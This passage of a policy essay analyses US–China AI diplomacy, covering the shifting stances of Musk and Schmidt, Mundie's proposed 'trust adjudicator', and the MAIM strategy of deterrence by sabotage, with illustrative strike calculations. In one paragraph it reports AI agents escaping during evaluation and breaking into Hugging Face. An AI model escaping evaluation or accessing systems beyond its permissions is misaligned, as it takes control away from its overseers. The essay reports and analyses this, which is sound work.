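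Musk's views on AI regulation also meant he was not a neutral witness to what his hosts thought. Butts reports that Musk saw fear of China staying outside international rules as the biggest obstacle to regulating AI elsewhere. If Beijing was on "team humanity", that obstacle was gone, so his argument at home depended on the claim being true.

The timing of his own AI project invites suspicion too. He made the "team humanity" remark on the day he launched xAI. In April 2023, weeks after he signed the letter calling for a pause, Insider reported that he had bought about 10,000 graphics processors for a generative AI project at Twitter. Meyer was right not to call this hypocrisy outright, since the letter covered only models more powerful than GPT-4. But pausing those models would have given a newcomer time to catch up.

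Musk probably did tell officials in Beijing that a machine might overthrow the Party. His interests can't fully explain that warning, which was unlikely to flatter the Party, and he had been warning about superintelligence for years before he had an AI company to protect. His interests give more reason to doubt his report of how the officials responded, which nobody else has confirmed.

### "Dario is right"

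By 2026 Musk had much more to lose from a pause. SpaceX had bought xAI that February and owned the largest AI data center in the world. Quiroz-Gutierrez reports in *Musk says frontier AI models should face peer review from rival labs* that Musk told The Economist in July that the leading companies should hold a call about safety every few weeks and review one another's models, with governments stepping in only as a last resort.

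On 12 September, Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, published an essay arguing that the leading laboratories must improve their models more slowly. Musk replied "Dario is right" within hours, according to Global Times' *How US AI executives' calls for a safety slowdown* (2026). News outlets reported his reply as a call for slower development.

Musk soon narrowed his remark. In a partial transcript that Li published in *马斯克提出AI安全新思路*, he said he meant that AI was now very dangerous, and that he had perhaps said more than he should have. The Paper's *马斯克质疑AI巨头自相矛盾* (2026) reports that he did not endorse Amodei's whole plan for a slowdown and regulation. It would therefore be wrong to call him a firm supporter of a slowdown in 2026.

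On 14 September a Reuters reporter asked the Chinese foreign ministry about the calls by Musk and others to slow down, and about their view that Chinese strength in AI could threaten US security. The ministry's spokesman, Guo Jiakun, replied that AI concerned the well-being of all humanity and should be open and inclusive. He said that "threat narratives", confrontation and vicious competition would only disrupt global governance, according to China News Service's *中方回应马斯克涉华言论* (2026). He did not say whether China would slow down if American companies did.

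State media were blunter, with Global Times attributing the American calls to a wish to keep control of the market. Qi (2026), in *US AI ‘slow down vs no moratorium’ is not real conflict*, quoted Chinese experts who thought both sides of the American debate wanted to contain China. Yet only seven months earlier, the *People's Daily* had printed Zeng Yi's case for a slightly slower pace. Chinese media could evidently publish that argument from a Chinese scientist addressing the whole world, but they distrusted it from American companies that were ahead.

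Later that day, Musk made a proposal that did include China, speaking by video to the All-In Summit in Los Angeles. *Elon Musk’s AI Safety Plan* (Abdullahi, 2026) lists xAI, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and several leading Chinese companies as the participants Musk wanted. Before releasing a model, each company would let its competitors run their own safety tests on it and raise the alarm if they found a problem. Musk thought this could start at once, without a new regulator or a United Nations meeting. Eastmoney's *想要AI更安全 先让对手来“挑刺”* (2026) reports that he considered China's participation essential.

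Under this plan, neither country would have to give up computing power, and a company would no longer be grading its own homework, as Musk put it. But the two countries' companies have little reason to trust each other with unreleased models. A tester can use a model's answers to train a copy, which American companies already accuse Chinese ones of doing. Musk replied that the logs would expose anyone who tried this. Even if they might, no court could easily punish a company in the other country.

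The plan would also miss part of the danger that prompted it. Musk's main example was the July break-in by OpenAI's agents at Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The agents escaped while OpenAI was evaluating them, so a check just before release could have come too late. To catch such an escape, rivals would have to examine a model while its maker was still developing it, but *Elon Musk calls for cooperation between US, China AI labs* (Ruberry, 2026) reported that experts did not expect a sweeping deal between the governments when Trump and Xi met the following week.

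## Did Schmidt move from negotiation to deterrence?

Schmidt's dated statements show that his position changed less than his proposals suggest. In 2021 he and Kissinger wanted diplomats to discuss AI before a disaster, and in March 2025 he co-wrote a plan for mutual sabotage, which makes his change appear the largest among the five advocates. But both before and after the plan, he wanted the United States to compete with China and to talk to it. Between his earlier and later statements, he came to believe that most of the American lead had gone.

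### Two generations ahead, and talking

In a November 2019 interim report, Schmidt's commission recommended wider export controls. He called the commission "pro-America" and promised that it would explain how to win the competition in its final report, according to TechNode (2019).

The final report followed in March 2021. In *Letter from the Chair and Vice Chair*, Schmidt and Work wrote that "we must win the AI competition" with China. They explained the urgency with Kissinger's idea that leaders have the most room to act when they know the least.

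In *Joint Written Testimony* (2021) to Congress that month, the two men and two fellow commissioners said that to win, the United States should stay at least two generations ahead of China in advanced chips and work with allies to control exports of the machines that make them. Defense One (2021) quotes Schmidt's worry that "we are ahead but that they are catching up".

In their testimony, the commissioners also urged Washington to affirm that only people may authorize the use of nuclear weapons, and to seek the same commitment from Russia and China through diplomacy. They wanted a forum where rivals could discuss how AI might make a crisis more dangerous. But they opposed a worldwide ban on autonomous weapons, which they thought neither feasible nor in the American interest at the time. Klein reported in the South China Morning Post that the commission thought the United States could compete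 with China without ending joint AI research or all trade in technology.

Schmidt made a similar case under his own name in *AI, Great Power Competition & National Security* (*Daedalus*, 2022). He warned that AI might find nuclear forces that are now hard to detect, such as submarines, leaving a country unsure it could strike back. He therefore argued that rivals should explore limits even while they competed. He suggested "some form of AI arms control" or, if that was too ambitious, smaller steps to build confidence. The first talks would aim only to give each side a general idea of the other's activities and red lines.

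Like Kissinger, Schmidt admitted AI is hard to count, and thought checking for hidden systems was difficult or impossible with the technology of the time. In the same essay, he called for export controls and repeated the goal of a two-generation lead in chips.

### Less sure of the lead

When Musk and others called for a six-month pause in 2023, Schmidt said it would "simply benefit China", Fortune (2023) reported. He wanted everyone to meet as soon as possible to discuss guardrails. A month later he told a House committee that technology was the defining competition between the United States and China, with AI at its center, according to Fox News' *Former Google CEO says AI at 'center' of technology competition*.

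By late 2024 Schmidt had begun to doubt that the United States had a lead to lose by pausing. Mao and Patel (2024), in *Former Google CEO Eric Schmidt Says U.S. Trails China in AI Development*, covered his Harvard appearance with Allison that November. Their headline may be stronger than his remarks. They quote him as saying that restrictions on chips "worked for a while" and that Chinese firms had apparently assembled enough chips "to pull it off". In a Bloomberg interview about a new book, probably from the same month, he said he had been wrong to think China was two years or more behind, and that its best models had caught up or come very close, according to the machine transcript in CEOInterviews' *Eric Schmidt on AI competition*.

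He also told the Harvard audience that even a few months' lead might matter a lot. The first country to build machines that can do scientists' work could use them to speed up all its other research.

Schmidt and Allison both favored a limit on automatic weapons, and Schmidt called it the most obvious one for the United States and China to agree on. That position is in some tension with the testimony he had signed in 2021, though the two can be reconciled because the commissioners had insisted that a human commander authorize the use of such weapons. Still, four months before he published a plan for deterrence, he emphasized a negotiated limit more than he had as chairman.

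### What was new in March 2025

*Superintelligence Strategy* departs from Schmidt's earlier statements on what the United States can hope to achieve. The commission had wanted America to win, whereas Hendrycks and colleagues argue that a state seeking outright dominance in AI would invite its rivals to disable its AI project. Nolan (2025), in *Former Google CEO Eric Schmidt sounds the alarm over a ‘Manhattan Project’*, described this as a warning that an all-out national effort to build superintelligence could backfire.

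The plan also gives chip controls a different purpose. In 2021 and 2022 Schmidt wanted them to help keep China behind. Under the plan, governments would track chips to keep them from terrorists and small pariah states, an aim China could share. This change fits his remark at Harvard that the restrictions on China had worked only for a while.

Much of the older program remains. A third of the strategy is about competing, including by making more chips at home. Under the plan, rivals would also tell each other how they would respond to various provocations and allow some transparency into their data centers, and they could hardly do either without talking.

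It is hard to know how much of the plan is Schmidt's own. Hendrycks is the first author, and Schmidt did not propose sabotaging AI projects in the 2021 testimony or the 2022 essay. In the essay, he feared that AI would make calculations of deterrence "illusory" because weapons might change in ways their makers had not expected. The 2025 plan partly avoids that problem by threatening data centers instead of finished programs. But Schmidt later made the argument without his co-authors. In a TED talk in May 2025 and at an AI expo in Washington in June, he described a rival about six months behind the United States and advancing quickly, according to Fortune (2025).

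### Shanghai, San Francisco and an uncertain date

Seven weeks after the Washington speech, Schmidt appeared at the World AI Conference in Shanghai. Cheng (2025) noted in *China releases AI action plan days after the U.S* that Schmidt met the city's Party secretary, Chen Jining, two days before the conference opened. Chen had also met Musk in 2023.

According to the organizers' account (WAIC, 2025), Schmidt said on stage that the United States and China shared an interest in stability, preventing war and human control of AI. He wanted them to discuss AI that controls weapons, copies itself or learns on its own. Tang (2025) reported in *Google Ex-CEO Eric Schmidt Urges Global Cooperation on AI Rules* that he cited Kissinger's view that two sides with a common goal can reach an agreement. Washington and Beijing had once built diplomatic relations from nothing, and he thought they could do something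 similar for AI.

That September, Schmidt spoke about the race again at the All-In Summit in Los Angeles. According to Buntz's (2025) summary in *‘Don’t screw it up’*, his message was that the United States could still win. According to *'Major Geopolitical Issue'*, he said chip restrictions had constrained China's pursuit of general AI, but that most of the world might choose China's open models over America's closed ones.

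In a video that spread on Chinese social media in June 2026, Schmidt said he liked having a real competitor but disliked China's focus on open-source AI, which he said was largely outside the control of the United States or anyone else. He also said the chip restrictions were starting to fail. IT之家's *谷歌前CEO施密特批中国AI开源* (2026), from a Chinese technology news site, traces the video to an expo in Washington run by the Special Competitive Studies Project (SCSP), a nonprofit he founded. The article dates the expo to May 2026 but also calls it SCSP's second, which was held in June 2025, so the remarks may be a year older than the article says.

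On 1 July 2026 the Ukrainian outlet ZN.UA (2026) covered a discussion with the economist Alan Blinder in which Schmidt put China half a year behind the US in AI. On 22 October he told the Masters of Scale summit in San Francisco that the gap was about six months, according to China Daily's *谷歌前CEO：中美AI差距仅6个月 未来全球多数国家或用中国模型* (2026). He reportedly added that the competition was not zero-sum, China was not America's enemy, and the two should cooperate through rational dialogue. China Daily is a state newspaper and paraphrased these remarks instead of quoting them, so he may have phrased them less warmly.

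| Date | Where he spoke | The gap | Chip restrictions |
|---|---|---|---|
| March 2021 | Washington | US ahead, China catching up | Wanted tighter ones |
| November 2024 | Harvard | China level or ahead, by the Crimson's account | "Worked for a while" |
| September 2025 | Los Angeles | US can still win | Have constrained China |
| June 2025 or May 2026 | Washington | Less than six months | Starting to fail |
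| October 2026 | San Francisco | About six months | Not mentioned in the report |

Schmidt's estimates of the gap between the US and China don't shrink steadily. In October 2026 he recalled that the gap had been one to two years only a year or two earlier, but at Harvard, almost two years before, he had spoken as if China had already closed it. He may be imprecise about such numbers. Still, his estimates usually show the gap narrowing, which agrees with the independent estimates that put China about half a year behind in 2026.

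### A change of mind, a fixed view or a message for each audience?

Schmidt still wanted talks after March 2025 and went to Shanghai that July to call for them, which suggests that he had not abandoned negotiation for deterrence. He had also supported competition with China before March. He chaired a commission that told America to win the AI competition, and he opposed the proposed pause in AI development because it would help China.

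There is more evidence that Schmidt fits his message to each audience. He said in Washington that he disliked China's promotion of open models, but in Shanghai, according to the organizers, he argued against giving up on openness. If the Washington video dates from June 2025, he made the two remarks within two months of each other. The Shanghai reports also don't mention sabotage or chip restrictions, though the organizers and the Chinese news outlet that wrote them may have left those subjects out.

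But the difference is mostly in tone. He told the Shanghai audience that users can strip the restrictions from an open model after its release, much the same danger he had complained of in Washington. He has also told American audiences things he would have left out if he were only trying to please them. He urged Congress to seek commitments from Beijing in 2021, and if China Daily is right, he told a business audience in San Francisco that China was no enemy. He could not have hidden the sabotage plan from his Chinese hosts either, because he had published it under his own name.

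The statements best support the remaining reading, that since at least 2021 he has held one view, which is that the United States should compete with China, deter it and talk to it. The 2022 essay contains all of this except the threat of sabotage. He did change his mind about the purpose of competition. Winning looked like a safe goal when he thought the United States could stay two generations ahead, but once he thought the gap was a few months, he began to see a bid for total victory as a possible cause of war. He still wants American companies to lead, as he made clear at the All-In Summit, so he seems to distinguish between being ahead and being so far ahead that a rival panics, though he has not said how large a lead would be too large.

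### His investments

Schmidt has had money in AI throughout, and critics objected most strongly to the investments he made while he chaired the commission. CNBC's *Google’s Eric Schmidt Helped Write AI Laws Without Disclosing Investments* found that he invested in Beacon, a logistics start-up that uses AI, five months after his appointment, and then made a handful of other AI investments. Shaub, of the Project on Government Oversight, told CNBC that you should not be "helping yourself to AI investments" while steering government policy on AI. Schmidt's spokesperson replied that he had "given full compliance on everything", and CNBC found no sign that he had broken any rule. He had filed a 38-page disclosure of his financial conflicts, but the government withheld all of it in response to a records request, according to EPIC, a privacy group.

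In 2019, the year Schmidt promised to say how America would win, his private foundation put about $17 million into an investment fund, according to the Tech Transparency Project's *Eric Schmidt Cozies Up to China’s AI Industry*. Campaign for Accountability's *Tech Transparency Project Uncovers New Ties Between Eric Schmidt and Chinese AI* (2024) reports that the fund feeds into Hillhouse Capital, a Chinese private equity group. The stake gives him a reason to want good relations with China and makes his public alarm look less than wholehearted. But it is small relative to his fortune, which Forbes put at $39.2 billion in July 2026, according to the Revolving Door Project's *Eric Schmidt*.

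His defense interests give him the opposite incentive, since the companies involved stand to gain when governments fear a rival's technology. *Witness Disclosure Requirement* (2023), the form he signed before testifying to the House committee on China, lists Rebellion Defense, which makes military software, and SandboxAQ, an AI and quantum technology company, among the firms he directed or advised. He also runs a drone maker, Swift Beat, which agreed in July 2025 to supply Ukraine.

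By 2026 he also had a large stake in the American AI boom. His company Bolt plans enormous data centers in Texas. Fortune (2026) reported that he named Google, OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI among the possible first customers. In October 2026 a Fortune headline put his windfall from Anthropic at $20 billion. A free Chinese model competes with Anthropic and with most of the customers he wants, which is a good reason to treat his complaint about open models with caution.

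But the same interests do not explain the sabotage plan. Under that plan, rivals would threaten the largest AI data centers, and Schmidt now wants to own some. The plan also recommends building AI infrastructure far from cities, which suits a developer with land in Texas, but the threat of sabotage would be bad for business.

### Mundie's referee

In September 2025 Mundie and Thomas Friedman argued in The New York Times that the United States and China would have to cooperate on AI to keep trading with each other. Otherwise, Friedman joked, they would be left selling each other soybeans and soy sauce. Washington moved against TikTok because the app collects data on Americans and answers to a Chinese company. Mundie and Friedman argued that every product would raise the same suspicion once AI was in cars, robots and artificial hips.

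Mundie's answer is a "trust adjudicator", a program inside every AI-enabled product that checks each action before the product carries it out. Suppose someone tells a household robot to take a parcel from a neighbor's porch:

1. The robot's main AI works out how to do it and passes the planned action to the adjudicator.
2. The adjudicator compares the plan with the written law of the country. Theft is illegal in both the United States and China, so it blocks the action.
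3. If no written law applied, it would turn to what Mundie calls *doxa*, the beliefs about honesty, fairness and respect for life that societies share without writing them down.
4. The robot acts only if the plan passes.

Mundie thinks the check has to be automatic because human regulators are too slow and only AI can regulate AI. Neither country would adopt the other's laws. He and some colleagues trained a language model on 200 fables from two countries to teach it the unwritten rules. He said this small experiment showed promise.

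Three US–China working groups would build the system, one handling the technology, one the law and one the diplomacy, much as American and Soviet negotiators once divided up their work. The two countries would then require any country that wants to trade with them or connect to their AI systems to install the adjudicator. A country that refused would lose access to the world's two largest economies, so enforcing the scheme would require no threat of attack.

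The adjudicator proposal has serious weaknesses. Beijing would have to confirm that the adjudicator in an American product was the agreed version and that nobody had tampered with it. This is the same verification problem as before, but with millions of devices to check instead of a few hundred buildings. Schmidt's point in Shanghai also applies, because someone who can strip the restrictions from an open model could probably remove the adjudicator too. Chinese law forbids political speech that American law protects, so an American product sold in China would have to censor its users. The adjudicator also governs only what products do after they go on sale, so it would not stop either country from training a superintelligence, the event that Schmidt and his co-authors fear most. Friedman and Mundie acknowledged that the whole project might be impossible.

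The Internet Society's *Entering a New Era of Human Civilization* (2026) reports that Mundie and Friedman discussed the idea in January 2026 at Stanford, where several departments had begun to study such frameworks.

By May 2026 Mundie was asking for something narrower. Anthropic and OpenAI had restricted their newest models because the models were so good at finding and exploiting software flaws. In The New York Times' *The U.S. and China Have a Common Foe* (2026), he told Friedman that Washington and Beijing had long been able to shut down each other's power grids, which had amounted to mutual assured destruction. The new models could give the same ability to small groups that neither government can deter. He wanted the two countries to control who gets such tools and to build defenses against them, "if only on this narrow issue".

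Mundie and Schmidt largely agree on keeping dangerous AI from terrorists, which is also part of *Superintelligence Strategy*. They differ over the standoff between the US and Chinese governments. Mundie describes it as already existing and seeks a pact against third parties, while Schmidt and his co-authors would extend the standoff to AI projects.

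## How would deterrence by sabotage work, and would it be stable?

Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang think a standoff over AI projects is already forming, because a state that built superintelligence would threaten its rivals. If it kept control of the AI, it might soon be able to disarm them, and if it lost control, it could endanger everyone. In TIME, Hendrycks and Schmidt ask American readers to imagine that Beijing has taken the lead and is about to build AI that improves itself.

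A lead of about six months, the usual estimate for the United States, does not sound decisive. The argument depends on what *Superintelligence Strategy* calls an intelligence recursion, meaning fully autonomous AI research in which machines design their successors. If a recursion made research ten times as fast, a rival that reached the same point six months later would by then be five years behind at the old pace. Hendrycks and Khoja (2025), in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, add that the leader would not need any particular wonder weapon, because it could invent and field every kind of weapon faster than anyone else. (Adam Khoja is a researcher at Hendrycks's Center for AI Safety.)

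People would also supervise the machines least during a recursion, so they would be most likely to lose control then. A recursion therefore raises both fears, and Hendrycks and his co-authors treat it as the main thing to deter.

### From spying to strikes

The plan arranges a state's possible responses as a ladder. It starts with espionage, which intelligence services carry out anyway, and rises through covert sabotage of training runs, open cyberattacks, and physical attacks on data centers. The top rung, according to *Refining MAIM* (2025), is broader hostilities that threaten things unrelated to AI. That essay comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), where Yudkowsky works, but gives only its author's views. A small attack warns the rival and leaves it time to back down, and it may stop the project without a larger one.

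Hendrycks and Khoja argue that today's AI projects are easy targets for a powerful state. The data centers are too big and hot to put underground easily, most companies' security is lax, and a determined government could block the supply of the best chips for months or years.

*Superintelligence Strategy* recommends keeping AI projects exposed, and making the standoff safer in other ways:

- Governments would tell each other which projects would provoke which responses, and revise these warnings through regular talks.
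- Companies would build the largest data centers far from cities, so that an attack would kill fewer people.
- Each side would let the other see what its data centers are doing, eventually through inspections that rely partly on AI.
- Neither side would fortify its projects in a way that looked like preparation for a bid for dominance.

The advice against fortifying follows the same logic as the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty.

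Deterrence is one of three parts of the strategy. The second is nonproliferation, which is needed because deterrence would not work on terrorists, who may have no data centers to sabotage. Governments would track advanced chips much as they track bomb materials, companies would guard the files that contain their trained models, and developers would build in safeguards against misuse. The third part is competitiveness, which means staying strong during the standoff. For example, a state would make its own chips in case China attacks Taiwan, where most of the best ones are made, and secure its supply of military drones.

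Hendrycks and his co-authors present MAIM as a description of how states are likely to behave, and they do not call for attacks. Wildeford and Delaney, in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won’t work*, found it hard to tell whether MAIM was a prediction or a recommendation. In the comments, a defender of the plan admitted that the paper could have been clearer and said it was both. On that reading, states can already cripple each other's large projects and have reason to do so, and they should preserve that mutual vulnerability as the technology changes. The plan therefore recommends keeping attacks possible, a policy that a government could reject.

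### MAIM is not MAD for computers

The name invites a comparison with mutual assured destruction, but the two work differently.

| | MAD | MAIM |
|---|---|---|
| What a state deters | The use of weapons both sides already have | The building of a system neither side has |
| When it carries out its threat | After an attack | Before the project succeeds |
| What it must detect | Missiles on their way | A project crossing a line that may not be precise |
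| What keeps the peace | Each side's weapons survive a first strike | Each side's AI projects stay open to attack |
| What the rival suffers | Near-certain destruction | A delay of unknown length, perhaps followed by something worse |
| How long it has to last | Indefinitely | Some years, until verification can take over |

Mazarr, a strategist at the research organization RAND, which does much of its work for the US government, argues in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* that MAIM reverses the logic of MAD. In Mazarr's account, the US and the Soviet Union avoided direct war because neither could gain from striking first. Under MAIM, each side would depend on being able to strike first and would constantly watch for the moment to do it.

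Hendrycks and Khoja accept that the two structures differ but reject the conclusion. They call MAIM a form of preemption and compare it to US action against Iran's nuclear program. Critics object that an attacked state might not be able to retaliate or might not know whom to blame. Hendrycks and Khoja think this is the wrong standard, because MAIM does not depend on retaliation and sabotage can ruin a training run even if the saboteur is never identified.

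They are right that sabotage can stop a project without anyone knowing who did it. But their plan also uses early, small attacks to warn a rival that it has crossed a line, and anonymity undermines that warning. If American engineers find that somebody has corrupted a training run, and can't tell whether it was China, Russia or a disgruntled colleague, the United States won't know which line it crossed or whom to negotiate with.

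### What sabotage did to Iran's nuclear program

If MAIM resembles the campaign against Iran, that campaign's record is the best available evidence of how it might go. The Stuxnet worm, widely attributed to the United States and Israel, wrecked centrifuges at Iran's Natanz enrichment plant in 2009 and 2010. According to MIRI, it probably damaged only about 11 percent of the machines it could have reached. Iran replaced them and was soon enriching more uranium than before. Assassins killed several Iranian nuclear scientists in the following years. In April 2021 an explosion cut the power at Natanz, and within a week Iran was enriching uranium to 60 percent, the closest it had come to weapons grade.

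The 2015 nuclear deal did more to shrink the program. Under it, Iran removed about two thirds of its installed centrifuges, shipped most of its enriched uranium abroad and accepted close inspection. The United States left the deal in 2018, and Iran rebuilt its program. In June 2025 Israel and then the United States bombed Iran's nuclear sites. Iran suspended cooperation with the IAEA in July, and the agency could no longer account for about 440 kilograms of uranium enriched to 60 percent.

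Up to that point, sabotage and strikes had delayed Iran's nuclear program several times without ending it, and had sometimes led Iran to speed it up or hide more of it. But Iran had stopped short of building a bomb for more than two decades, probably in part because it feared attack. In March 2025 American intelligence agencies still judged that it was not building one, and the bombing began three months later. Other countries may conclude that staying below a line does not keep them safe, which would make any future line harder to enforce.

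Iran is also a poor guide to whether a state would dare to attack. It had no nuclear weapons, and its attackers could withstand its retaliation in 2025, when it fired missiles at Israel and at an American base in Qatar. China and the United States, by contrast, could destroy each other's cities. Governments have often held back even against weaker opponents. The Kennedy and Johnson administrations considered attacking China's nuclear sites before its first test in 1964 and decided against it, although China could not yet have retaliated with nuclear weapons.

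### An illustrative calculation: when would a state strike?

Suppose China is deciding whether to attack an American AI project. All the numbers here are invented. If the project brings the United States dominance, China suffers a harm of 100. If China strikes, it pays a cost of 20 in retaliation and risk of war, and for the moment assume that the strike always works. With p as the probability that the project leads to dominance, waiting costs China 100p on average and striking costs 20. China therefore strikes when

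p × 100 > 20, or p > 20%.

At 25 percent, China would attack even though it thought the project was three times as likely to be harmless as dangerous.

China can only estimate p from intelligence reports. Suppose 100 projects look alike from outside, and ten of them would bring dominance. China's spies raise the alarm over 80 percent of the dangerous projects but also over 20 percent of the harmless ones. That makes 8 justified alarms and 18 false ones, so after an alarm the probability of danger is 8 ÷ 26, or 31 percent. This is above the threshold, so China strikes. Without an alarm, the probability is 2 ÷ 74, or about 3 percent, so China waits. It launches 18 needless strikes and misses two dangerous projects.

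The table repeats the calculation with better and worse spies. The total loss is 20 for every strike plus 100 for every dangerous project missed.

| Dangerous projects flagged | Harmless projects flagged | Probability of danger after an alarm | Needless strikes | Dangerous projects missed | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 10% | 50% | 9 | 1 | 460 |
| 80% | 20% | 31% | 18 | 2 | 720 |
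| 60% | 40% | 14% | 0 | 10 | 1,000 |

With the worst spies, an alarm is such weak evidence that China never acts on one. China therefore makes no needless strikes, but an American government that knew this could ignore the threat of sabotage.

The size of the harm China fears matters as much as the quality of its spies. *Superintelligence Strategy* describes losing the race as a threat to a state's survival, so a harm of 1,000 may fit its argument better. With the cost of striking still at 20, the threshold for striking drops to 2 percent. With the spies in the table's middle row, a project that raised no alarm would still have a 3 percent chance of being dangerous, so China would attack all 100 projects, 90 of them needlessly. Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr (2025) warned of this kind of outcome in *Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage*, a RAND commentary published within days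 of the plan. In a passage that Mazarr later quoted, they predicted that each side would watch the other "with an intensity verging on paranoia".

Greater expected harm from escalation has the opposite effect. If China thought a strike would probably lead to nuclear war, it might expect the war to do more harm than the strike could prevent, and so never strike. The standoff is stable only if both governments think the stakes are high enough to make the threat believable but not so high that they would act on a faint suspicion.

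### Where is the line?

AI research becomes automated gradually, unlike a nuclear attack, which is unmistakable. Wildeford and Delaney call this a "salami slicing" problem, since a developer can advance in steps too small for any one to justify an attack. MIRI adds that there may be no separate activity to forbid. Training a model to be the best at programming will probably also make it better at AI research. Its abilities can grow after training as engineers give it better tools, and even its developers often can't predict how capable it will be.

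Hendrycks and Khoja reply that they have named a line, the intelligence recursion, and that a line need not be exact. American generals have indicated that the United States might answer a sufficiently destructive cyberattack on its critical infrastructure with nuclear weapons. They have not specified how destructive the attack would have to be, yet rivals seem reluctant to test the threshold. Laws that forbid "unreasonable" conduct also work without an exact definition. *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, Delaney's December 2025 review of the debate, adds that NATO has never announced exactly when it would shoot down a Russian aircraft, but Russia is still more cautious than it would be if nobody ever fired.

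Ambiguity can deter, but the cyberattack example also counts against MAIM. If the threat of nuclear retaliation has kept rivals from attacking the American power grid, it might also keep China from attacking American data centers, which the economy and armed forces increasingly depend on. That would make MAIM's threats of sabotage less believable.

The line is also very close to the danger, because a recursion is what the authors fear most. A state that waited for one to start would have little time to respond. MIRI finds it plausible that a recursion would run too fast for any response, while Hendrycks and Khoja say that most projections allow months to years. If that proves too optimistic, they think transparency between the two sides would make it easier to agree on earlier lines.

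Deterrence by sabotage also faces a political problem. As Hendrycks and Khoja point out, most frontier companies are planning for a recursion, so governments would be threatening each other over something their own companies intend to do. To avoid provoking sabotage, Washington would first have to restrain American companies, which Allison doubted it would do without a catastrophe.

### Can the other side see it being crossed?

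*Superintelligence Strategy* assumes that outsiders could see a recursion happening. AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025) argues that reliable observation is harder than that. Outsiders can estimate how many chips a data center contains, but they can't tell what the chips are doing. Rehman and colleagues doubted that intelligence on a rival's progress would ever be good enough to justify starting a war. Delaney adds that Chinese leaders might see the evidence and misread it, because influential people in China are more skeptical than their American counterparts that today's kind of model can lead to superintelligence.

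The plan's remedy is to use the threat of sabotage to demand inspections. MIRI calls this circular because the threat is not believable unless someone can monitor whether the line has been crossed, and that monitoring requires the inspections the threat is supposed to obtain. A state could avoid this problem by threatening things it can already see, such as data centers doing harmless work or assets unrelated to AI, but that would be blackmail, and the target would have every reason to resist.

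Hendrycks and Khoja answer that poor visibility is a danger in any race to superintelligence, with or without MAIM. They argue that fearful states would spy, misjudge and perhaps attack anyway, and that open communication would at least reduce the mistakes. Abandoning the plan surely would not make the fear disappear. But a government that has publicly promised to act when a rival crosses a line may find it harder to ignore a doubtful alarm than one that has made no such promise. The plan reduces the number of false alarms if the inspections happen, but without inspections it could make each false alarm more dangerous.

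In *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), a collection from RAND and the University of Pennsylvania, the political scientist Sarah Kreps argued that the most dangerous time is the murky period before very powerful AI arrives. A faster and more open race might therefore be safer, whereas MAIM would make that period longer. In the same collection, Miles Brundage, formerly of OpenAI, warned that speed leads companies and countries to cut corners on safety. If Brundage is right, the delay is worthwhile, but only if the two sides can see enough to avoid a mistaken attack.

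### Would an attack stop the project?

Rehman and colleagues thought that neither country could hit the hundreds of AI-related targets in the other's homeland without using nuclear weapons. MIRI adds that developers save copies of a model as they train it, so after sabotage they can go back to the last good copy. An attack on the hardware would probably reach only some of it, as Stuxnet did. The essay describes war games in which the American and Chinese teams often sabotaged each other's AI projects, and the projects slowed down but never stopped. It acknowledges that this is a small sample.

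In the illustrative calculation, if a strike stops the project only half the time and otherwise achieves nothing, the threshold for attacking doubles to 40 percent, and an alarm no longer justifies an attack in the middle row of the table. If strikes work less than a fifth of the time, China should not attack even when it is certain of the danger.

Weak sabotage also fails to deter. Rehman and colleagues pointed out that a state that halts its own project loses about as much as one whose project a rival destroys, so it might as well try. Suppose that success is worth 100 to the United States, that stopping is worth nothing, and that a successful attack costs it 20 in ruined equipment. If q is the chance that sabotage succeeds, going ahead is worth

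100 × (1 − q) − 20 × q,

which is positive unless q is above 83 percent. To deter the United States with sabotage that works half the time, China would have to raise the loss from 20 to 100, and it could do that only by attacking much more than the project. MIRI makes the same argument in the language of deterrence theory. Making a project fail is deterrence by denial, and threatening wider harm is deterrence by punishment. If denial is unreliable, MAIM becomes a system of punishment, which tends to be more likely to escalate.

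Hendrycks and Khoja reply that the plan can be useful even against a rival that refuses to stop. The rival would have to spend money and time on defenses, which would slow its research. It might also choose less risky methods if a recursion was most likely to provoke an attack. And if it fortified its data centers and refused to talk, everyone else would know what it intended. Delaney mentions that sabotage could also work without destroying anything, because if the United States suspected that China had tampered with a model, it might not trust that model in a weapon or a war plan.

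These are good reasons to think that sabotage could slow a project. They give less support to the claim that no state would try to gain dominance, especially since a developer that knew a rival planned to attack its largest site could spread its chips over many sites.

Two parts of the strategy also require different levels of security. Companies must guard their models well to keep them from terrorists, but MAIM only works if rival states can spy on those same companies and disrupt them. Delaney notes that anyone who wants MAIM should oppose the highest level of security, which is designed to keep out the most capable states. A company could in principle keep out criminals while remaining open to Chinese intelligence, but it would find that hard to defend to its customers or to Congress.

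### Would it start a war?

Wildeford and Delaney think China might be too afraid of American retaliation to carry out its threats. The 2018 US nuclear posture review said the US might respond to a sufficiently damaging cyberattack with nuclear weapons, and a missile strike on a data center would be even more provocative. Governments also regard training an AI model as a normal commercial activity and bombing another country's buildings as an act of war.

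Hendrycks and Khoja want that perception to change. Rehman and colleagues called threats of sabotage "unilateral and coercive". Hendrycks and Khoja reply that the coercion begins with the state that seeks total dominance, and that its rivals would be defending themselves. They expect norms to adapt and point out that MAD would have sounded absurd in 1930. They may be right, but the norm against attacking a nuclear power's territory has helped keep the peace since 1945, and it would be reckless to weaken it before anyone knows whether a new norm would hold.

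The case for taking the risk depends on how much power superintelligence would bring. James Fearon of Stanford argued in the collection by Kreps and colleagues that it would not overturn nuclear deterrence. An AI would have to find and disable nearly every weapon in an enemy's arsenal, with no chance to rehearse, against an opponent that could use decoys, move its weapons at random and keep its command systems off every network. If Fearon is right, China's survival would not depend on coming first, so it should be slower to strike. But China's leaders would act on what they believed, as Karl Mueller, who co-wrote the RAND commentary, pointed out in the same collection. Fear of a disarming strike could cause a war even if such a strike were technically impossible.

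Delaney's review tries to put a number on the whole chain of events. It breaks the argument into three claims:

1. China comes to expect that it will lose almost all its power if the United States alone builds superintelligence (about 70 percent likely).
2. If so, China takes action that delays American AI by at least six months (about 60 percent).
3. If both of those happen, the United States backs down and does not risk a world war (about 60 percent).

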